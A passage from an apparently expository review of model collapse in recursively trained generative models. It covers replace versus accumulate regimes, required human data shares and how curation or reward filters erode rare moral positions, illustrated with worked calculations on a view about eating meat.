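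Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that the error stays small even as the human share of the data approaches zero, provided that the batches are large enough and a small change in the model's parameters makes only a small change in its output. The required batch size grows very slowly with the number of rounds. Dey and Donoho did not establish what happens as the human share approaches zero, because they let the batches grow while holding the number of rounds fixed. For bell-curve data, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives an explicit condition on how the share of model output in each new batch may vary.

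Without such smoothness, keeping the human data may not be enough. Barzilai and Shamir constructed a model that fits the human data almost perfectly in the first round but gives a tiny probability to values that never occur in those data. With a fixed probability, at least one such value appears among the first model's outputs. If one does, the second model moves a large share of its probability into a narrow spike at that value, even though the training set still contains all the human data. Barzilai and Shamir call the construction artificial and think that neural networks mostly satisfy their smoothness conditions, at least approximately.

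### Faces without glasses

Models can lose rare features even when their average error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces. When each model's outputs replaced the earlier data, the generated faces became less varied until they all looked alike. When the outputs accumulated alongside the earlier data, the test error rose much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce minor features such as glasses and accessories.

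An accumulate model could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them. The researchers suggest that glasses had come to occupy a smaller part of the model's internal space, so random sampling seldom reached them. In a language model, this would correspond to a moral view whose default share has fallen close to zero but which the model can still express when asked. The experiment shows that accumulation can preserve an ability without preserving how often a model uses it, though it does not show that this happens in language models.

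Such a change can easily go unnoticed in average loss, just as overall perplexity barely moved in the earlier example of a rare position. In the TinyStories experiments, GPT-2's average loss fell by about 0.07 under accumulation. Even a sevenfold rise in perplexity on 0.5% of the test stories would have added only 0.01 to that average.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found a similarly uneven effect in a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The study measured separate skills on school mathematics problems as the model was fine-tuned on accumulated synthetic data. Skills that were already strong improved further, while weak ones deteriorated. According to the paper, overall accuracy is too coarse to reveal this.

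### A rare position under drift alone

A simple calculation with invented numbers can track the share of a moral position directly. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 human texts about eating meat (0.5%) call it wrong. In each round, a model learns from its training data and writes 1,000 new texts. The calculation assumes that the model learns the shares of the two views exactly (perfect fit) and that its texts are random draws from those shares (unbiased sampling). Nothing favours either view, so only drift can change the share.

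Under replace, this is the Wright–Fisher process, which biologists use to describe how gene variants spread or vanish by chance. As in the simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues studied, only one view survives in the end, and each view's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. Riis proves the same for words: a form that fills $k$ of $M$ places will eventually disappear with probability

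$$1 - \frac{k}{M}$$

With 5 texts in 1,000, the view that eating meat is wrong has a 99.5% chance of disappearing.

| Rounds | Replace: chance that the view has vanished | Replace: standard deviation of its share | Accumulate: standard deviation of its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.22 points | 0.11 points |
| 5 | 21% | 0.50 points | 0.16 points |
| 10 | 42% | 0.70 points | 0.17 points |
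| 20 | 63% | 0.99 points | 0.17 points |
| No limit | 99.5% | 7.1 points | 0.18 points |

Under replace, the expected share stays at 0.5% only because gains in some runs offset losses in others, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to a single series of models. After ten rounds, the view has vanished in 42% of runs, and its share averages about 0.87% in the rest. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for a bell curve whose width each model estimates from the last model's output. Averaged over runs, the squared error grows without limit, yet in almost every run the curve narrows until hardly any variety remains.

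Under accumulate, the five human texts never leave the training data, so the share cannot reach zero. It still varies, but each new batch matters less than the one before, exactly as in the regression. With $p = 0.005$ and $N = 1{,}000$ texts per round, the standard deviation approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(\frac{\pi^2}{6} - 1\right)} \approx 0.0018$$

or 0.18 percentage points. The final share will therefore usually lie between about 0.3% and 0.7%. The formula subtracts 1 because the calculation takes the human texts as its starting point. If they are themselves a random sample of what people write, their share already has a standard deviation of 0.22 points around the true one. Unlimited rounds of accumulation add less uncertainty than that original sample contained.

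Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analysed the same kind of process for a list of categories with fixed true shares. They proved that when every round adds the same number of model outputs, the expected squared error never exceeds about 2.6 times that of the first model. (The calculation above gives a limit of about 1.6 times.) They also found that accumulation cannot produce a better estimate than the first model's unless new human data are added, and they confirmed this in simulations with 50 categories. Accumulation can therefore protect a position that the human texts contain, but it cannot restore one that they lack or correct a share that was wrong from the start. They also trained a small GPT-2-style model on summaries of film plots, and its perplexity under accumulation neither improved nor got much worse.

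Keeping some old text is not enough if the developer chooses it at random. In another version of Riis's model, the collection has a fixed size, and each round replaces a random fraction of it with model output. The chance of eventual disappearance is still $1 - k/M$, whatever the fraction. Replacing a quarter of the texts instead of all of them makes drift about 2.3 times slower, but model output eventually replaces every human text.

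Riis ran this process for twelve rounds on the writings of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. With full replacement, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary survived, compared with 83% to 86% when a quarter was replaced each round. In a separate test, the process also removed unusual spellings that Riis had added to Austen's text, because drift removes rare forms whether or not they are worth keeping.

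Randomly choosing texts for training does less harm if the developer keeps the full collection. To save computing time, a developer might train each model on 1,000 texts drawn from everything accumulated so far. When Dey and Donoho simulated this, the error seemed to level off at a higher value than under full accumulation, though they could not tell whether it would keep rising slowly. In the meat example, the standard deviation of each model's share would be about 0.31 points instead of 0.18. A model might occasionally see none of the five human texts, but a later one could still learn from them.

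The danger from drift depends on the number of texts that express a view, not only on their share. If 5,000 texts in a million called eating meat wrong, then after ten rounds of replacing the data with model outputs, the chance of having lost the view would be negligible, and its share would have a standard deviation of only 0.02 percentage points. Drift is thus mainly a danger in small fine-tuning datasets and for views that very few texts express.

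### What counts as collapse

Whether accumulation prevents model collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions. Three concern average error: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or rises without limit. Four concern the distribution of outputs: variety shrinks, major groups of data vanish or merge, rare content is lost, or content appears that is unlike anything in the original data. The last concerns how much a model improves with additional data.

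With accumulation, the expected squared error in the meat example ends up about 64% higher, which counts as collapse if any rise in average error is enough. It does not count under the definition Gerstgrasser and colleagues use in their theory, which requires the error to grow without limit. Nor does it count as a loss of rare content, because the view never disappears. The face models' error rose slowly, but glasses went missing from their output, so they lost at least some rare content despite accumulation.

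Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no research that linked the other kinds of collapse to the choice between replace and accumulate. They predict that as synthetic text accumulates, average error will not rise catastrophically but models will lose some rare content, though they cannot tell how much or how fast. Two of the four also worked on the TinyStories experiments, so this warning comes from researchers who generally defend accumulation. A later position paper, *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), accepts that catastrophic rises in error often result from the unrealistic replace regime. It argues that the loss of rare content still threatens small languages, dialects and marginalised viewpoints, because they are already rare in the original data.

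Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many warnings about collapse give no timescale. In the simplest model with a fixed list of outputs, the average number of rounds until only one output remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy (a measure of variety). With the amount of text on the internet, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. This is much less reassuring about rare views, which can disappear earlier. In the meat example, which has only two positions, losing either one is total collapse, but the average can still mislead. Under replace, it takes about 63 rounds on average for only one position to remain, but in half of all runs the rare view has disappeared by round 13.

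### Low sampling temperature and limited capacity

The calculation for the rare position relies on unbiased sampling, but developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens still more likely. If a model answers "Is it wrong to eat meat?" with a single word and would say yes with probability $p$, then at temperature $\tau$ it says yes with probability

$$\frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}$$

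A share of 0.5% falls to about 0.05% at a temperature of 0.7, and to about one in 46 million at 0.3. The effect may be weaker in longer answers, where it depends on which words determine the position.

At a temperature of 0.3, the models in the example would almost never write that eating meat is wrong. If each round's outputs replaced the earlier data, the view would probably be gone after one round. If the outputs were added to the earlier data instead, the five human texts would remain, but after ten rounds they would be five among 11,000, or about 0.05%. The view's share of the data would shrink at the same rate as the share of human text.

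The TinyStories results suggest that average loss would not reveal this. Under accumulate, the fourth GPT-2 model had almost the same loss at a temperature of 0.3 as at 1.0 (1.75 against 1.74), although lower temperatures make the generated text less varied. Under replace, the low temperature severely degraded the models, and perplexity reached about 19,000 by the tenth.

A model may also lack the capacity to learn rare content accurately. Xu and colleagues show that when each model's estimates have a systematic error, models trained only on synthetic data collapse faster, and datasets must grow even more quickly to prevent collapse. Suppose every model in the example expresses the rare view only 80% as often as its training data do. After ten rounds, the view's expected share would fall from 0.5% to about 0.05% under replace and to 0.33% under accumulate. Accumulation slows the decline but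 does not stop it, whether the bias comes from the model or from a filter.

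## How much human data each training round needs

A developer can fix the human share of each round instead of letting it shrink as model outputs accumulate, but researchers disagree widely about how large the share must be. Some conclude that synthetic data should be exponentially scarcer than human data, while others conclude that almost any human share is enough. They make different assumptions about the models' errors and about whether old outputs stay in the data, which leads them to different answers. They also try to preserve different things.

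### Why no percentage suits every model

Suppose again that 0.5% of human texts about eating meat call it wrong, and that every model expresses this view only $k$ times as often as its training data do. Let $h$ be the human share of each round, with the latest model writing the rest. The share $m$ of the model's answers that express the view then follows

$$m_{t+1} = k\,\big[h \cdot 0.5\% + (1-h)\,m_t\big]$$

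and settles at

$$\frac{k\,h \cdot 0.5\%}{1 - k(1-h)}$$

The table shows where the view's share settles for an accurate model ($k = 0.99$) and a less accurate one ($k = 0.8$). The calculation was made for this reference and does not account for chance.

| Human share of each round | View's final share, accurate model | View's final share, less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.02% |
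| 10% | 0.45% | 0.14% |
| 50% | 0.49% | 0.33% |
| 100% | 0.50% | 0.40% |

With 10% human text, the accurate model preserves the view almost as well as with 100%, while the less accurate model keeps it at about a third of the level that human text alone would give. There is no threshold at which the view suddenly becomes safe. Keeping it within a tenth of its human-only level takes about 8% human text for the accurate model and about 64% for the less accurate one. A developer who only wants the view to remain somewhere in the training data needs much less human text.

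The required share of human data also depends on which outcome is measured, because a share that keeps average loss steady may still be too small to preserve a rare view.

### A fixed set of human data

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a developer who reuses the same human data in every round and adds outputs from the latest model only. They write $\lambda$ for the ratio of synthetic to human data, so the synthetic share is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They proved that retraining is stable if

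$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the human data and the best model the architecture can represent. The constant $\alpha$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from that model, and $L$ measures how much this sharpness can vary between data points. Even with a perfect architecture ($\varepsilon = 0$), the ratio of synthetic to human data must stay below 1/2, so less than one third of the training data can be synthetic.

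Under this condition, a model that starts close enough to the best one gets closer every round. With finite data, it stays near the best model, at a distance that depends on the sample size. The developer needs a good first model and enough of the original data, but no new human data.

The limit of one third came from the method of proof. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, mostly studied outputs that people had curated, but they also improved the result for uncurated outputs. If $L\varepsilon < \alpha$, they need only

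$$\lambda < \frac{\alpha}{2L\varepsilon}$$

The better the architecture fits the human data, the more synthetic data this allows. The table converts both conditions into shares.

| Mismatch $L\varepsilon/\alpha$ | Synthetic share allowed by Bertrand and colleagues | Synthetic share allowed by Ferbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 36% |

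These figures are hard to apply to a language model, because a developer would have to estimate all three constants. Stability also means returning to the best model the architecture can represent, and that model may understate a rare view. $\varepsilon$ is an overall distance, so it can be small even if the model omits a position expressed in 0.5% of texts.

Bertrand and colleagues tested their theory on image generators, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and found that the share of human data needed for stability depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures of objects and animals, a diffusion model stayed stable even when half the data were synthetic. On 70,000 photographs of faces, the same type of model was stable only for $\lambda$ below about 0.5. Training on synthetic data alone failed in every case. Over the rounds, the diffusion models' recall, which measures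 how much of the real variety the generated images cover, rose while the quality of individual images fell.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analysed a simple language model that learns how often each token follows a given context. Each round trains the model on the same $N$ human examples and $n$ new ones from the latest model. They proved an upper limit on how far, on average, any later model can move from the first. The limit does not grow with the number of rounds, but it can grow exponentially with $n$, so they recommend using exponentially less synthetic data than human data.

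This recommendation is much stricter than it needs to be for keeping a view's share stable. With 65 possible characters and a million human examples of what follows a context, the limit guarantees a total shift below 0.1 only if the developer adds no more than eight synthetic examples. Another formula in the same paper, for how concentrated the model's probabilities become, supports a milder conclusion. It implies that the variance of a share $p$ around its true value settles at about

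$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1 + \frac{n}{N+2n}\right)$$

The first term is the chance error in the human sample, and the second is the drift that later rounds add. The bracket never exceeds 1.5, however large $n$ becomes. A developer therefore has little reason to limit synthetic text because of drift alone, provided that all the human examples stay in the data and the model copies proportions without bias.

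Seddik and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on Shakespeare's works. Its next-character probabilities moved further and further from the first model's when it trained only on synthetic text, but stayed close when the training data still included the original text.

### Whether any lasting synthetic share does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argued that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that adding more training data stops improving the model. In their linear regression, a share $p_2$ of the examples comes from a source that follows a slightly wrong rule, and $c^2$ measures how wrong it is. With $d$ input variables, $n$ examples in total and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the test error is roughly

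$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p_2^2 c^2$$

Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second. In the meat example, suppose that 10% of the training texts come from a model that never calls eating meat wrong. The view that it is wrong then makes up 0.45% of the data instead of 0.5%, and collecting ten times as much of the same mixture will not change that share.

The harm from synthetic data may be too small to matter. With 100 input variables and both $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ equal to 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds 0.0001 to the error. The error from limited data falls to that level only at a million examples. If half the data are synthetic, the added error is 0.25, and the error from limited data falls to that level at 400 examples.

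Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on different mixtures of original children's stories and synthetic copies of them. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement from longer training. They expected improvement to stop eventually, but observed only the slowdown in this experiment. The original stories also came from a language model, as in the TinyStories experiments.

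Hardt (2026) is more hopeful, and argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that repeated training moves a model toward whatever part of the data does not depend on the model. Suppose that clicks on a video depend 90% on how prominently the last model displayed it and 10% on its quality. The influence of the first model's ranking shrinks by a tenth each round, while quality contributes again every time. After many rounds, the model therefore ranks the videos by quality.

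In language-model training, human text plays the role of quality. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of human text and $P_t$ that of the model after $t$ rounds. If each round mixes a share $h$ of human text with output from the latest model, then

$$P_{t+1} - P^* = (1-h)(P_t - P^*)$$

If 10% of each round's training data is human text, the gap between the model and human text falls to about 35% of its original size after ten rounds and to 10% after 22. With 1% human text, the gap takes 229 rounds to fall to 10%. Mixing in human text can restore a position that the model has lost. With 10% human text, a model that starts out never calling eating meat wrong would call it wrong in about 0.33% of its answers after ten rounds.

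Hardt shows that a fixed human share is sufficient for this but not necessary. The share can shrink toward zero as long as its sum over all rounds is infinite. For example, the gap eventually disappears if the human shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the share shrinks too quickly and about 29% of the gap remains.

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the synthetic data. In Dohmatob and colleagues' main result, the source of synthetic data keeps the same error however much data the developer collects. Hardt's synthetic text comes from the latest model, which has already learned from human text and so makes smaller errors each round. Hardt also assumes unlimited data and a model that reproduces its training distribution exactly, which rules out both drift and the systematic understatement in the first table. If that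 understatement is present, a fixed human share stops the decline but leaves a permanent gap.

Hardt's result also applies only if the human text is independent of the model. If people adopt opinions or phrases from chatbots, their writing partly repeats what earlier models produced. Even independent human text pulls the model only toward the views in that text.

### Pools that keep old outputs

Hardt's equation for mixtures assumes that the developer discards old outputs after each round. If they stay in the data, new human text has to compete with everything already there. When a round brings the total to $N_{t+1}$ texts, of which $r$ are new human ones, the gap shrinks only by the factor

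$$1 - \frac{r}{N_{t+1}}$$

If every round adds $r$ human texts and $g$ generated texts, the gap after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $t^{-r/(r+g)}$. The table compares the two policies, assuming the initial pool is as large as one round's additions.

| Human share of new text | Rounds until the gap is a tenth, old outputs discarded | Rounds until the gap is a tenth, old outputs kept |
|---|---|---|
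| 50% | 4 | about 130 |
| 10% | 22 | more than 10 billion |

Keeping old outputs protects against drift, as the accumulation experiments showed, but it also makes old mistakes slow to correct. This does no harm if the pool starts as representative human text, which has no missing positions to restore. But new human text will take a very long time to restore a moral position if the pool starts with text from a model that had already lost it. A developer in that situation would do better to remove the old outputs and keep the human texts.

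### When new human text arrives every round

When the set of human texts is fixed, synthetic data cannot add information, because all of it derives from that set. Synthetic data can add information when every round brings new human text and the developer can no longer use the old text, because the latest model's outputs carry information from texts the developer no longer has. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) gives privacy law as a reason a developer might lose access to old text, since it can limit how long a company keeps personal data.

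Suppose each round has equal amounts of new human and synthetic text, and the human text gets weight $w$ in training. For an average, such as the share of texts that express a view, the long-run variance relative to that from one human batch alone is

$$\frac{w^2 + (1-w)^2}{1-(1-w)^2}$$

The variance is lowest at $w \approx 0.618$, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where it is also 0.618. Using only the new human text ($w = 1$) gives a variance of 1, and a human weight of 10% gives 4.3. In this example, adding synthetic text improves the estimate whenever the human weight is above one third.

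He and colleagues found the same best weight in several classes of statistical model, and *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) reports it for models flexible enough to fit their training data exactly. In every setting in the second paper, the best weight for human data is at least half. These results concern average error and assume that the developer can tell human from synthetic text, which is increasingly difficult for text from the web. By one estimate, up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora is AI-generated. A developer who counts such text as human will overestimate the human share.

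### Experiments with several language models

That estimate appears in Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, which also reports one of the few language-model experiments that vary the share of human data. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. One copy learned from science questions, the other from school mathematics, and both from a collection of books. In each of 15 rounds, the models trained on 12,500 examples. None, half or all of these came from the models' pooled outputs, and the rest were original data.

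The table gives each model's loss (lower is better) and the cosine similarity between the two models' outputs.

| Measure | Start | After 15 rounds, no synthetic text | After 15 rounds, half synthetic | After 15 rounds, all synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model's loss on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model's loss on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
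| Mathematics model's loss on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity on science prompts | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity on mathematics prompts | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Similarity on book passages | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Half synthetic text was the best choice as judged by loss. Each model stayed good at its own subject and learned the other's. But the two models' outputs converged about as much as they did with no original text. A share of human text large enough to prevent a rise in loss may therefore fail to keep models different from one another. Vu and colleagues warn that such models could converge on certain viewpoints.

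The experiment cannot show whether this happens to moral views, because two models that both learn to solve a mathematics problem should give similar answers, and cosine similarity often misses differences in stance. The worry is greater for moral questions, where two models might start with different positions and each learn the average of the two.

Hodel and West (2025) tested whether using more models slows collapse in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a set of Wikipedia articles among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled all the outputs, then divided them equally among the models for the next round. A single model had the lowest perplexity at first but deteriorated quickly. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best. The group of 16 started badly, because each model had little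 data, but improved over time.

In a variant, Hodel and West replaced 10% of the synthetic text with original text in every round. This lowered perplexity, most for the single model, but hardly changed the best number of models. The share of human text and the number of models thus seem to be partly separate safeguards.

Hodel and West suggest that a model learns more from another model's outputs than from its own. They acknowledge that part of the benefit of using more models comes from each one training on less of the degraded text, though their later checks suggest that this does not explain the whole effect. The models differed only in which Wikipedia passages they had seen, and the score was the average of their separate perplexities, so the experiment does not show whether models with different moral outlooks would keep them after repeatedly training on pooled text.

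### The number of human texts behind a percentage

A human share of 10% could mean 600 human texts in a round of 6,000, or 600,000 in a round of six million. If 0.5% of human texts call eating meat wrong, the smaller set contains about three such texts and the larger one about 3,000. A random set of 600 has a 5% chance of containing none. If it contains none, a developer who reuses it in every round will never train on a human text that expresses the view. Drawing a new sample from a larger archive each round, as Shumailov and colleagues did, gives each round a new chance of including such a text.

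Drift depends mainly on the number of human texts. Under the variance formula derived from Seddik and colleagues, if 0.5% of texts express a position, about 7,500 permanent human texts keep the standard deviation of that share to 0.1 percentage points, however much synthetic text the developer adds. For a position expressed in 0.1% of texts, it takes about 37,500 human texts to keep the standard deviation to the same one-fifth of its share. In both cases, about 37 of the human texts express the position.

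Systematic error depends on the human share instead. In the first table, the less accurate model settles at 0.14% with 10% human text, whether the round contains three texts that express the view or 3,000. A large archive of human text will not correct systematic error if nine tenths of every round is synthetic. A high human share also does little to prevent drift when the human set is tiny.

A developer who is short of human text can raise its share of the training data by repeating it. Three texts defending a view, each repeated 1,000 times, carry as much weight in training as 3,000 different ones, but they still contain the arguments of at most three people. The model might then express the view at the right rate while giving only a few of the reasons people have for holding it.

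## When filtering or reward disfavours a moral position

Keeping the human texts protects a rare position against drift because chance errors partly cancel. One round may contain too few texts that condemn eating meat, and the next too many. But a filter that disfavours those texts lowers their share in every round, so its effects add up.

Accumulation keeps drift bounded because each new batch counts for less than the one before. But if filtering or reward disfavours a position in every round, the effects add up. The effect in round $i$ is scaled by $1/i$, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. The position's share can therefore fall towards zero even if the developer never deletes a human text.

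### How curation changes a model

The main theory of such filters comes from Ferbach and colleagues, who had image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the pictures users picked. A model trained on it learns what users like without being given a reward.

In the mathematical version, the model produces $K$ candidates $x_1, \dots, x_K$ and a curator keeps one of them, with probability

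$$P(\text{keep } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. The next model trains on the kept outputs. With two candidates, this is the formula that reward models use for a judge's choice between two answers. The quantity $e^{r}$ can be called a text's selection weight. If $K$ is large and each model reproduces its training data exactly, a text's probability changes from one round to the next by the ratio of its own weight to the average weight:

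$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Texts with above-average weight become more common. This raises the average, so texts that were slightly above it may later fall below it. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if no human data enter the loop, the average keeps rising until the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. This holds for any $K$ of at least two, provided the first model sometimes produced such outputs. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, and all others vanish.

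The filter acts on individual texts, so a position can survive if some of its texts reach the top reward. Suppose 5% of texts condemn eating meat, and a tenth of these score as well as the texts on the other side. In the long run, about 0.5% of the model's texts will still condemn eating meat, but all of them will be the kind the curator likes. If the curator likes only climate arguments against eating meat, the arguments about animal suffering will disappear.

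Repeated curation also resembles RLHF with a KL penalty that weakens every round. After $t$ rounds with large $K$, the model's distribution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the optimum of RLHF started from the first model with $\beta = 1/t$. That makes $\beta$ 0.1 after ten rounds and 0.01 after a hundred. No developer has to choose such a weak penalty, because each round corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1 relative to the model that generated the candidates, and that model changes every round.

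### A position with half the selection weight

The following calculation uses invented numbers. At the start, 5% of human texts about eating meat call it wrong, and the first model writes such texts at the same rate. The curator gives them half the selection weight of other texts. $K$ is large, every model fits its data perfectly, and the batches are so big that drift does not matter. If a share $m$ of the candidates condemn meat, their share of the kept texts is

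$$S(m) = \frac{\tfrac12 m}{\tfrac12 m + (1-m)} = \frac{m}{2-m}$$

so one round of selection reduces 5% to about 2.6%.

**Replace.** The ratio of condemning texts to other texts starts at 5/95 and halves every round. After ten rounds it is 1,024 times smaller, so condemning texts make up about 0.005% of the total, or roughly one text in 20,000.

**A fixed human share.** If human texts make up a share $h$ of each round and kept outputs of the latest model make up the rest, the position settles where

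$$m = h \cdot 0.05 + (1-h)\,\frac{m}{2-m}$$

Multiplying out gives $m^2 - (1 + 1.05h)\,m + 0.1h = 0$. The share is the smaller solution, which is 0.9% with 10% human text and 3.4% with 50%.

**Accumulate.** Each round adds a batch of kept outputs as large as the original human dataset. After $n$ batches the share in the pool is

$$m_n = \frac{n\,m_{n-1} + S(m_{n-1})}{n+1}$$

This reduces a 5% share to 3.8% after one batch and 1.7% after ten. When $m$ is small, $S(m)$ is close to $m/2$, so each batch multiplies the share by about $1 - \tfrac{1}{2(n+1)}$. The product of these factors falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the share halves each time the number of batches quadruples.

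| Rounds | Replace | 10% human text each round | 50% human text each round | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 0 |

After ten rounds, human texts make up only an eleventh of the accumulated pool, but the position against meat still does better than with a fixed human share of 10%. This is because the pool contains outputs from early models, which condemned meat more often. The advantage lasts for about 40 rounds. After that, the position does better with the fixed share, because the accumulated pool receives no new human text to offset the filter.

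Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for bell-curve data in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Without a filter, accumulating data keeps the variance from shrinking to zero. If the developer keeps only the outputs closest to some target, the variance shrinks to zero even though all the original data remain. It shrinks at least as fast as some inverse power of the number of rounds, $n$. In the meat example the power is one half. More generally, if the disfavoured texts carry a fraction $s$ of the normal weight, their share falls roughly as $n^{-(1-s)}$.

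Qiao and colleagues considered filters meant to keep synthetic data realistic. For instance, a hospital might keep only outputs that resemble its own patient records, and so discard realistic outputs about kinds of patients it never sees. A developer who keeps the answers closest to a small sample of human writing could lose a moral position in the same way, even if nobody disliked it.

The results depend heavily on the invented weight of one half. If texts condemning meat carried 90% of the normal weight, ten rounds would leave them at 1.8% under replace and 4.1% under accumulate, and a human share of 10% would hold them at 2.7%. The results also depend on the number of candidates. With half weight but only two candidates per choice, the share after ten rounds of replace would be 0.09% instead of 0.005%, because a condemning text would face only one competitor and would usually have a one-in-three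 chance of being chosen.

### What mixing in human text guarantees

Ferbach and colleagues proved two theorems about loops that mix human data with curated outputs. The first shows that a model that starts at the human distribution will leave it. As long as some texts receive more reward than others, the average selection weight rises above its level in human text and stays there. Human data therefore limit the drift but don't return the model to the human distribution. In the example, the share settles at 0.9% or 3.4% rather than 5%.

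The second theorem limits how far the model can move. With $\lambda$ curated outputs for every human text, and $\lambda$ below $1/(K-1)$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{human}}) \le -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big)$$

The condition requires more than half of the data to be human when the curator chooses between two candidates, and more than three quarters when there are four. Even then, the bound is too loose to ensure that a rare position survives. With two candidates and one third curated data, it allows a KL of up to 0.69, but removing a 5% position entirely produces a KL of only about 0.05.

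Including unfiltered human texts in the training data gives better protection. If a share $h$ of the data is human and 5% of the human texts condemn meat, at least $h \times 5\%$ of the training data will condemn it, however strongly the filter disfavours that position. A model that fits its data perfectly will therefore condemn meat in at least 0.5% of its outputs with 10% human text, and at least 2.5% with 50%. This minimum applies for any number of candidates, but is no longer guaranteed if the filter also screens the human texts.

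Ferbach and colleagues illustrated their theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and a filter kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognised. The mix of classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When filtered images made up one third of the training data and real images the rest, the classes stayed about equally common while the reward rose and then levelled off.

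The second reward is closer to how a moral position might be disfavoured. A judge that favours confident answers has a bias similar to one toward length, and it could give lower scores to a position whose defenders usually write with many qualifications.

### Whether disagreement among curators protects rare positions

So far all curators have shared one reward, but real judges disagree about meat. Whether those who condemn it preserve that position depends on how the developer combines the judgements.

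Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, added a random personal preference to each candidate's reward, drawn separately for every candidate as if a different person had scored each one. When there are many candidates, only a text's average selection weight matters, and without human data the model again converges to the texts with the highest average. The outcome is the same whether every curator gives condemning texts a weight of 0.5, or nine in ten give them 0.4 and the tenth gives them 1.4.

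Zhao and colleagues also found the exact resting point for a loop with human data and many candidates. If $\alpha$ is the human share, $Q(x)$ the average weight of a text and $c$ the average of $Q$ over the model's final outputs, then the final probability of a text is its human probability multiplied by

$$\frac{\alpha}{1 - (1-\alpha)\,Q(x)/c}$$

Setting $Q$ to one half for condemning texts and 1 for all others gives the same 0.9% and 3.4% as before. The results hold for each prompt separately, so a position can survive on one question and disappear on another.

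Without human data, the outcome is also very sensitive to small changes in reward. Two positions with exactly equal rewards keep their shares for ever, but any lasting difference, however small, eventually eliminates one of them. This can take a long time. If one position has 99% of the other's weight, the ratio between them takes about 69 rounds to halve.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues reached a more hopeful result by combining judgements differently. They let one of two groups make each choice by applying its own preferences to all the candidates, with the first group making a share $q$ of the choices. They proved that both groups' favourite outputs can then survive without any human data. If neither group much likes what the other prefers, the first group's favourites end up with a share close to $q$.

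This works because each group makes a fixed share of the choices. Suppose that people who strongly prefer texts condemning meat make one choice in ten. They will pick such a text whenever one appears among the candidates, so the rarer these texts become, the more likely each one is to be kept.

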